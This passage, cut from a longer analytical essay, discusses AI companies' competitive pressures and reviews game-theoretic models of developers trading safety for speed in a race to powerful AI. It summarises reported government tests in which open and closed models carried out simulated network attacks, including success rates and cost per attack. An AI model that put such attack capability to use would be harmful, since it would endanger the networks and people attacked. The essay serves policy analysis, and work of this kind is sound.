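The data feedback loop that Choi and colleagues describe may be a more durable limit. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, from the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed developers could train directly on their users' feedback, which a follower can't download. The newsletter has also described open models as in ["perpetual catch-up"], arguing that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible while open ones make older tasks cheap.

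### Companies that rent or specialise

Apple is the largest company to have stopped trying to match the most capable AI models on its own. It had promised a much more capable version of Siri but had to postpone it in March 2025. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multiyear agreement under which Apple bases its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had earlier reported a price of about $1 billion a year, which is roughly 0.25% of Apple's revenue and a tiny fraction of what Google spends on data centres.

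Apple tried to build a better Siri, so it was not abstaining on principle. Its delay is still a useful test of whether a company must match its rivals' capabilities. Apple reported record iPhone sales in the last quarter of 2025, when the better Siri was still missing. Its customers were buying phones, and those who wanted a good chatbot could install another company's. The matching claim fails for a company in this position, at least over a year or two.

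Smaller companies can start from a rival's weights. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further for programming. Cursor needed a model that was very good at that one job, and repeating Moonshot's work on everything else would have been wasteful.

Frontier developers also specialise. Anthropic reached the frontier without selling an image or video generator, although OpenAI and Google both had them. OpenAI launched the video app Sora in September 2025 and announced in March 2026 that it would close it, while Google carried on with video. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lost its place among the leaders. Video generation takes a lot of computing power, and a customer who wants software written has no reason to care whether the same company offers it.

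Renting a model carries a risk that building one does not, because someone else can cut off access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos models, as Martin (2026) recalls in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. A foreign company that had built a product on Mythos would have lost access through no fault of its own. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, but the models available that way lag behind the leading ones.

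### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot is a rare example of a developer that chose a lower score on a hacking test than its model could have had. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model, K3, had scored 33 percent. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) says the company acted amid growing fear that more independent AI systems would make hacking much easier.

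Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. It still had the leading open-weight model in December, and there is no sign that customers left because of the missing points. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim that competitors must match each other's capabilities, though the sacrifice was small and involved a skill that few paying customers are likely to want.

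The sacrifice also achieved less than one might expect. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, describes tests on new simulated networks. According to Martin, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, did so in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and two is too small to show that either model is better. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, and AISI cautions that success on them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

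The most likely explanation is that hacking depends on skills that Moonshot had good reason to keep. A model that can read a large program, find the mistake in it and carry out a long plan will be good at both repairing software and attacking it. Removing texts about attacks takes away some specialised knowledge but leaves those general skills. To eliminate the hacking ability, Moonshot would probably have had to accept a model that was worse at programming, and it would then have lost customers.

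Closed developers can also keep a capability and restrict who may use it. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and Martin reports that in December the company also said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Anthropic gives up sales this way but still has the capability, so a rival that worries about what Anthropic can do in private has as much reason to match it as before.

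### Technologies that earlier competitors turned down

In the 1960s, supporters of Boeing's planned supersonic airliner warned that America would lose its lead in aviation unless it matched Concorde, which Britain and France were building, and the Soviet Tu-144. Congress stopped paying for the Boeing project in 1971. Only two airlines, both then owned by their governments, bought Concorde for regular service, and together they flew fourteen aircraft. Boeing did very well with the slower and much larger 747. It could do without a supersonic airliner because passengers preferred cheaper fares to faster flights, and because noise kept supersonic flights off most routes over land.

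The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme. For about two decades, the United States lacked a weapon that its main rival had, and it suffered no military defeat as a result. It had nuclear weapons to deter any attack, so biological weapons would have added little. A country without such a substitute might have judged the risk differently.

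Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had built a tool that could identify people from photographs of their faces but had decided not to release it. Google lost very little by holding back, because its advertising business didn't need the tool. But the technology later reached the market anyway, when Clearview AI, a small company with nothing else to sell, built something similar and sold it to police forces.

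Kodak matched its rivals in digital cameras and still failed, although it is often cited as a warning to companies that don't follow. It built an early digital camera in 1975, and by 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than anyone else. It went bankrupt in 2012 because digital cameras destroyed its film business without ever earning as much, and phones then replaced the cameras.

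### Which capabilities are hard to forgo

A capability is hard to forgo when the rest of a developer's products get worse without it. Long reasoning and programming are the best examples. Reasoning improves answers in nearly every subject, and a model that writes good software also helps its developer build the next model. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the main Chinese developers all have both. None of them has refused outright, so the only evidence of the penalty for refusing is how quickly they all followed. Being late is tolerable, since Anthropic released its first reasoning model five months after OpenAI and later overtook it on several measures.

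A company that sells mainly to programmers and businesses can do without image and video generation and, it seems, without the last tenth of a score on hacking tests. Research agents are harder to classify. Nearly every developer offers one, but that may be because they are easy to add to a good reasoning model, more than because a developer would lose much by not having one.

Whether a company outside the frontier must match the leaders depends on whether it has other products to sell and an AI supplier it can trust. Apple has both. A bank or phone maker in a country that the US government might cut off has other products but no supplier it can trust. It may reasonably want its own model, or at least weights it has already downloaded, even if they are a few months old.

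## How competition trades safety for speed

A developer that has fallen behind can hire more people, buy more chips or take less care, and taking less care is usually the quickest. Economists and game theorists have built several mathematical models of when a rational developer would take this shortcut. In these models, the loss of safety depends on the number of rivals, what they know about each other and how much they gain by being first.

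### The leader's margin

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that ruins every team.

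A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival's success. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the most capable team's lead over the next one, and let s be the leader's safety level. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so its AI would work with probability just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Staying behind is better as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

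With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1, and it can get 0.1, half of the leader's 0.2, by staying behind. At an enmity of 1, the follower gains nothing from the leader's success and would overtake at any positive level of safety. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90 percent. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could be completely safe.

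Taking these risks doesn't change who wins, because the most capable team comes first, just as it would have if every team had chosen complete safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, expresses a team's average payoff as the winner's expected safety multiplied by a number that depends only on enmity and the number of teams. If racing cuts expected safety from 1 to one third, every team can expect a third of what it would have got from joint restraint. In this model, competition alone erodes safety, because teams that decided together would choose complete safety.

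The maximum capability μ determines how much a team can gain by cutting safety. When μ is close to 0, the teams are so evenly matched that one can win by being slightly less careful, and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. When μ is large, talent and resources usually decide the race, so cutting safety gains little. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much to change μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

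### More rivals, and what they know

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous by shrinking the lead. Among n teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is μ/(n + 1). If μ and enmity are both 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average gap from one third to one sixth and raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out how much safety teams choose when they know less. Suppose a team knows neither its own capability nor its rivals'. Lowering its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The expected gain equals the expected loss when s = μ/(en). A team that knows only its own capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1). Both values of s are capped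 at 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands would have to cut safety across the board to gain an edge, even when it would have won comfortably. A team that knows its rival is close behind can see when a small cut in safety will decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a danger that comes from knowing something true.

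Adding teams does not always raise the risk of disaster, and neither does letting them know each other's capabilities. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Knowing rivals' capabilities can also lower the risk when enmity is low and the teams are evenly matched. If μ and enmity are both 0.5, two teams face a 67 percent risk when they know each other's capabilities and a 78 percent risk when each knows only its own.

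These results depend on a strong assumption about research, that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this assumption with a probability. Two states race, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win. Its chance of winning rises with its lead, following the same kind of S-shaped curve used earlier for competitive pressure. A parameter m sets how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the 2013 model.

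Less decisive races are generally safer because cutting safety barely improves the odds of winning. Luck also changes how information affects safety. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety to win. When luck matters a lot, the second reaction is weaker, because cutting safety gains little even in a close race. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps in the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows what will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. This is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about how near the end is, and some doubt that there is one.

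The historical evidence is thinner than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one case for each combination of public or private knowledge and a large or small gap. Their case for private knowledge and a large gap is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had built 40 long-range missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. In their account, credible information would have prevented the build-up. But after learning this, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which is unexpected if learning about a large gap calms a race.

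Their case of public knowledge and a small gap fits better. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had not been in a hurry, launched its own within four months, after a failed attempt in December. But this mainly shows that the Americans sped up, and gives little evidence of how many precautions they dropped. The number of missiles in the other case doesn't measure care either.

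In both of these models, only the winner can cause the disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax this assumption, because a state that loses the race may still run dangerous tests along the way. Every state becomes less careful, since its own precautions slow it down but it gets only part of their benefit. When enmity is 1 and neither state knows its own capability, making the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's halves the safety each state chooses, unless it was already at the maximum. This version seems closer to AI, where several developers run powerful systems at once and an accident could start at any of them.

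### Dividing chips and researchers

The number of competitors also affects how firms divide scarce chips and staff between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and less to safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

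Once the number of firms passes a critical point, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms still race. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. Winning then has an expected value of 40 − 120, or −80, while staying out as another firm builds AGI has an expected value of −120. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

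This reasoning assumes that somebody else will build AGI anyway. With these invented numbers, a firm that believed all its rivals had stopped would stop too, since 0 is better than −80. A firm can therefore race and ask for rules against racing without contradicting itself. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about AI leaders who call for regulation while investing billions. Their consistency doesn't show that they are sincere, because a company might also want rules that hurt its rivals more than itself.

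More resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses once the number of firms passes the critical number. Below that number, extra resources can lower the risk, because a firm with something to gain from safe AGI will spend some of them on safety. A limit on chips could then raise the risk. Nobody knows whether the number of frontier developers today is above or below the critical number, which depends on risks that people disagree about.

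A new developer also usually brings its own money and chips, so the industry's resources are not fixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each have their own resources, during a hypothetical period between AI that automates programming for AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab can divide its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three labs, that share rises to 50 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 75 percent. With four or five labs, the share is 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent.

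Gan took the 75 percent as an assumption from a published scenario, so only the differences between these figures are informative. For these figures, Gan also assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own danger, each lab may slow down as the number grows past three, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The advantage of arriving early matters about as much as the number of labs. If a head start improved a lab's odds only half as much, the risk with three labs would be 49 percent, a little lower than with two labs and the original advantage.

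Fewer firms would make the race safer in most of these models, and Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al. both consider mergers as a remedy. A merger would also give the surviving firm more power over its customers, and perhaps over everyone else.

### Release now or test first

Choi and colleagues study when a firm releases a finished product, rather than how much it spends on safety. Their model has two periods and two firms, each with a technology that is unsafe with probability λ. A firm that releases in the first period finds out at once whether its product is safe, and withdraws it for the second period if it isn't. A firm that waits can test its product in private. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only with probability β.

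A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker L in damages. Two firms that sell at the same time split the market, along with the profit or damages. If one firm releases a safe product first, it keeps a share k of the market, greater than half, when the other arrives.

If L is 1, λ is 55 percent and testing is perfect, releasing in the first period has an expected payoff of 0.45 − 0.55, or −0.10. The two firms together should clearly wait, since testing will reveal everything they need to know before the second period. But if the first mover keeps 70 percent of the market, a firm can gain an extra 20 percent of the market by releasing first.

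That head start is worth something only if both products turn out to be safe, because otherwise there is no rival to keep out. If the technologies are unrelated, the probability that both are safe is about 20 percent, and the head start is worth 0.04. If they are identical, the probability rises to 45 percent and the value to 0.09. Similar technologies therefore make an early release more attractive. AI companies copy each other's methods and hire each other's researchers, and the resulting similarity may lead them to release too soon.

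With identical technologies, neither firm would release alone, since 0.09 is less than the expected loss of 0.10. But if one firm releases, the other does better by releasing too, because they then split the market and the loss, which falls to 0.05 each. Both waiting and both releasing are therefore Nash equilibria. Choi and colleagues call the outcome where both release a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. Both firms would be better off waiting, and each would wait if it trusted the other to do so, which makes this a coordination game.

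If the first mover keeps 90 percent of the market, trust is no longer enough to make both firms wait. The head start is then worth 0.18, more than the loss from releasing alone, so each firm releases regardless of what the other does. The larger first-mover advantage turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. With unrelated technologies and a 70 percent share, the head start is worth 0.04, less than half the loss, and both firms wait.

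Competition can also make firms too hesitant to release, judged by their joint profits. This happens when tests are poor and the technologies are so similar that one firm's release reveals whether the other's product is safe. Suppose the technologies are identical, λ is 60 percent, testing catches three-quarters of unsafe products and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. A firm that releases alone expects to lose 0.20 in the first period and earn 0.24 in the second, for a total of 0.04. Its rival enters only if the product was safe and expects to earn 0.16. If both wait, each expects about 0.07. Neither wants to go first, even though a single release would raise their combined expected profit from about 0.14 to 0.20.

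Waiting for a rival to release first is a problem only if an early release is worthwhile, and the public may well prefer that no firm releases early. Choi and colleagues show that neither firm should do so if the harm to society is large enough and both periods in their model count equally. Their argument for learning from a release also requires that the firm can withdraw the product before it does more harm, and a firm can't withdraw an open-weight model.

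Neither problem arises when the danger is great enough. If L is 1 and the periods count equally, no firm releases early once λ is above about 73 percent, whether the firms compete or coordinate. Firms release too soon at more moderate levels of risk, where the expected loss is small enough for a head start to outweigh it. These results assume that firms know λ and pay the damages. A firm that is optimistic, or expects others to pay most of the damages, would behave as if the risk were lower.

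Choi and colleagues propose a liability rule to correct the second of these mistakes. If a safe product earns its maker 1 and benefits consumers by C, society gains 1 + C. If an unsafe product causes total harm D and the firm must pay damages L, the firm weighs 1 against L, whereas society weighs 1 + C against D. The two comparisons match when L = D/(1 + C). If consumers gain 4 for every 1 of profit and the harm would be 100, the firm should pay 20. Making it pay the full 100 would deter releases that were worth the risk, because the firm would bear all the harm but get only a fifth of the benefit.

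The rule has two limits. A company can't pay more than it owns, so no court could collect the right amount after a catastrophe. And even paying the right amount would only align the firms' joint interest with the public's, so each may still try to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also want to weaken the first-mover advantage and make technologies more varied, for instance by supporting open-weight models and giving academics more computing power. These aims can conflict. Open-weight models help latecomers, but if many companies build on the same one, as Cursor did with Moonshot's, their products will share its faults. Choi and colleagues think direct regulation similar to the European Union's AI Act may be justified where these measures aren't enough.

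### Whether safety slows a developer down

In all of these models, a firm must give up speed to be safer. A careful team loses points in one model, chips and staff in another, and a whole period in the third. If some safety work didn't slow a firm down, or made its product better, competition would do less damage than it does in these models.

Safety training can make a model less capable, a loss researchers call the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance compared with the same model before safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Huang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that safety training can disrupt a model's reasoning, and Li and colleagues, who found that training on written reasoning can severely harm its safety. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes how training for reasoning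 weakens a model's safeguards and restoring them then weakens its reasoning.

The safety tax varies a great deal with the method. *Mitigating Safety Tax* also cites Zhang and colleagues, who got a better balance by using shorter examples of reasoning in safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. These papers all propose ways to reduce the tax, so the researchers have some reason to present it as serious but fixable. Still, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of several kinds of evidence, also recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming one must fall when the other rises.

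Some safety work improves the product. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method of training models on human judgements of their behaviour. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Safety and product quality may overlap more for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) says that a safe agent does what the user intended, stays within the authority it was given and resists hostile instructions. Customers would want all three, since an agent that deletes the wrong account is both dangerous and a bad product. The paper also warns that training a model to resist attacks may leave it less safe than the original.

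Suppose we change the 2013 model so that the first 0.6 of safety doesn't slow a team down, and only safety above that level lowers its score. No team then has any reason to go below 0.6. A leader ahead by 0.1 can choose 0.7, because a follower at 0.6 can't gain any more speed by being less careful. At an enmity of 1, this change lowers the chance of disaster from 90 percent to 30 percent. Competition still removes the remaining 0.3 of safety, which is the part that customers don't reward, such as preventing rare accidents that would mostly hurt other people.

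*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that safety work that also makes models more capable can bring dangerous systems closer, and recommends that safety researchers report their work's effect on general capabilities alongside any gain in safety. Training on human feedback, for example, made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract millions of users, and ChatGPT's success set off much of the present competition.

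Even purely defensive progress can lead developers to speed up. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would reduce the risk from 75 to 63 percent if three labs kept their speed. But because each month is now less dangerous, the labs raise the share of computing power they use for capabilities from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Similarly, if a rule makes every lab use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the labs put all the rest into capabilities and leave nothing for customers, though the risk still drops to about 54 percent. The model assumes labs earn nothing from serving customers, so it exaggerates how much computing power they would move to capabilities.

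Even with better methods, safety work may still take time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rapid development threatens both careful work by developers and society's chance to adapt, and extra spending is a poor substitute for the months needed to notice and understand a problem. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent, and that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power. Under these assumptions, a slower lab is safer even if it spends nothing extra. But if labs learned nothing about safety over time, going slowly would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and in Gan's calculations even labs that decided together would not slow down.

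## Whether a shared danger stops the race

A company that pays for its own accidents has more reason to be careful as the accidents get worse. In the release model of Choi and colleagues, neither firm released early once the danger was high enough. But a catastrophe that ruins every competitor also ruins those that held back, so holding back offers much less protection. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that such a danger does not deter competitors at all, however large it is.

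### Why the danger can cancel out

In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI, and the first deployment ends the race. Deploying costs the leader I and brings a prize of V if the AGI is safe, which happens with probability π. The follower gets a share S of the prize. If the AGI is unsafe, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. The leader therefore expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. The expected loss (1 − π)D is the same for both, so the size of D doesn't affect whether leading is better than following. Leading is better once V is above I/((1 − 2S)π).

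Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, an unsafe AGI causes each player a loss of 100, and the follower gets no share of the prize. Leading is better than following if the prize is above 20, but the leader expects to gain only if it is above 120. With a prize of 60, the leader expects 30 − 50 − 10, or −30, and the follower expects −50. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the suicide region, because players there deploy even though they expect to lose. If the loss from an unsafe AGI were 1,000, the region would run from 20 to 1,020.

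The probability of disaster still affects the choice between leading and following, even though the size of the disaster cancels out, because the leader collects the prize only if the AGI is safe. If the chance of safety were 10 percent instead of 50, leading would beat following only for prizes above 100. Tan predicts that a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable accident, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. That follows if the players learn only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. If they learn that their own systems are less likely to be safe, Tan's formula implies some delay.

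A larger disaster can speed up the race when each player thinks it is the more careful one. Letting the rival lead seems to raise the chance of disaster, so each player sees deploying first as a way to protect everyone. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium. It equals the size of the disaster, D, multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of building a safe AGI. In the example, a player that gives its own AGI a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 45 percent has a premium of 5, which lowers its threshold from 20 to 10. If D were 1,000, the same player would deploy an AGI that offered no prize. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, though at most one of them can be right that his own company is the safest.

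Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first keeps the peace and loses nothing. The loss from a disaster then counts only against striking. If a first strike has a 50 percent chance of disarming the enemy and the other numbers stay the same, the prize for striking would have to exceed 120, or 1,020 if the loss from retaliation were 1,000. These thresholds are also the upper ends of the suicide region in the AGI example. Much of the contrast therefore comes from Tan's assumption that an AGI rival will deploy if you wait, while a nuclear rival will do nothing.

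### Making the leader pay or share

Because a loss that both players suffer cancels out, Tan looks for remedies that treat the leader and the follower differently. One is liability. In the example, a regulator could charge the leader an extra 200 for an unsafe AGI, twice each player's own loss. That would raise the threshold from 20 to 220, the point at which deployment starts to benefit the two players combined. Nobody could collect the money after a catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers deposit it in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

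No company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, as Tan acknowledges, but smaller sums would help. A charge of 20 would raise the threshold from 20 to 40. But in the formula the leader pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, whereas under the proposal it would lose its deposit for lacking a certificate. These have the same effect only if certifiers can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Tan also describes the players as sovereign, and it isn't clear who could make a sovereign state pay a deposit.

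The other remedy is to share the prize through a windfall clause, an advance agreement to redistribute very large gains from AI. If the follower were sure of 30 percent, the threshold in the example would rise from 20 to 50. At about 45 percent it would reach 220, and with an equal split nobody would give anything up to go first. But the follower has to believe the promise. Tan expects a winner-take-all race because AGI would let the leader dominate everyone else, and a leader that powerful could keep the whole prize.

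Inspection has mixed effects in this model. A leader that learns its rival is years away can take its time. But a follower that learns the leader is close to deploying may rush to deploy an unsafe system first, so Tan would combine inspection with prize-sharing.

### If the rival might also wait

Tan's comparison between leading and following leaves out the case in which neither player deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to each. With a prize of 60, a player whose rival is waiting gets 0 by waiting and −30 by deploying, so it waits. A player whose rival is about to deploy does better by deploying first. This is a coordination game, and mutual waiting is a Nash equilibrium throughout the suicide region. Once this case is included, the size of the disaster matters because it makes deploying alone worse than waiting. Tan has shown that a shared danger can't stop a player that expects its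 rival to deploy, but this doesn't establish that it can't stop a race.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline speed or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first, and accelerated development makes AGI riskier. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, both countries tend to accelerate. If the risk exceeds the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

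An example with invented numbers shows why both outcomes can be stable. Suppose that being first is worth 6 units more than being second, and that each country has a 50 percent chance of being first if they go at the same speed. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 90 percent. If a country that accelerated builds the first AGI, the extra danger does each country an expected 10 units of harm. Accelerating always adds 40 percentage points to a country's chance of being first, which is worth 2.4 units. If the rival is careful, accelerating also raises the chance that the first AGI is an accelerated one from 0 to 90 percent, which adds 9 units of expected harm. If the rival is accelerating, that chance rises only from 90 to 100 percent, which adds 1 unit. Each country therefore stays careful if the other does and accelerates if the other does.

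If the harm from the extra danger were only 2, both countries would accelerate whatever the other did, but if it were 30, neither would. A shared danger can therefore restrain competitors, but it works best on those that still believe their restraint will make a difference.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, each player should assume its rival will keep accelerating. This claim about the players' expectations of each other could be wrong in a particular case. Inspections or a signed agreement might change those expectations without changing the size of the disaster.

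The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* estimates how likely a catastrophe must be for pausing to make sense. Building alone wins W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so if a rival is pausing, it is better to pause too when p is above W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it is to lose the race doesn't matter here, because nobody loses while both sides are pausing. The author adds in a reply that restraint can become the only equilibrium if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation between states.

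### Stopping for good

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks, which one would expect from players in a coordination game, and then ask whether such firms would manage to stop.

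In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster ends all profits. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. It depends on the more advanced firm's technology and drops to zero once both firms have stopped.

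If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the danger does end the race. Neither firm goes beyond the point where the hazard rate equals the rate at which a firm could raise its profits by advancing alone. A firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too, because continuing alone would no longer be worth the risk.

Competing firms still stop later than they would if they decided together. Suppose a firm's progress raises its own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and the hazard rate starts at 5 percent a year and doubles every two years. When both firms advance, their profits grow by only 10 percent a year, so if they decided together, they would stop after two years, when the hazard rate reaches 10 percent. Competing firms stop after four years, when it reaches 20 percent. The chance of a disaster by then is about 35 percent, compared with 13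 percent after two years. The safety-erosion claim therefore holds in this example, although the firms do eventually stop.

Slow detection can remove that limit. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the delay would have to exceed 15 years if the rates are annual. But the hazard rate in that example is 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year, so the firms have a very strong reason to stop. With faster detection, they always stop eventually, though each would rather the other stopped first.

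Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm may be facing a "crazy" rival that never stops, rather than a rational one that weighs profits against danger. What happens depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. With the same rates and an average detection delay of two years, there are three zones of trust:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
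|---|---|
| Below about 9 percent | They race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| About 9 to 17 percent | They may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above about 17 percent | They can stop at once, and an endless race becomes less likely as trust rises |

If each firm sees a 50 percent chance that its rival is rational, two rational firms have at most a 4.4 percent chance of racing forever. But if that estimate is accurate, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one firm is crazy and will continue until disaster whatever the other does. The trust needed also depends on the danger. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the middle zone would disappear, and rational firms would race forever unless they put the chance that their rival is rational above about 38 percent.

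Faster detection can make cooperation harder before it makes it easier. If firms give each other an 8 percent chance of being rational, they can agree to stop at the same time when news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. If the news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they race forever, because each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below seven months, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

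All these results assume that the danger disappears once both firms stop. If it remained at the highest level they had reached, greater danger could prolong the race, since firms that already expect ruin have little left to protect. A firm would then stop when its proportional gain from advancing is no greater than λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard rate, λ′ is how fast it rises, and r is the discount rate. Suppose the gain is 0.20, λ′ is 0.03 and r is 0.05. The firm stops if the hazard rate is 0.05, which puts the threshold at 0.30, but continues if the hazard rate is 0.15, which lowers the threshold to 0.15.

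### Slowing down instead of stopping

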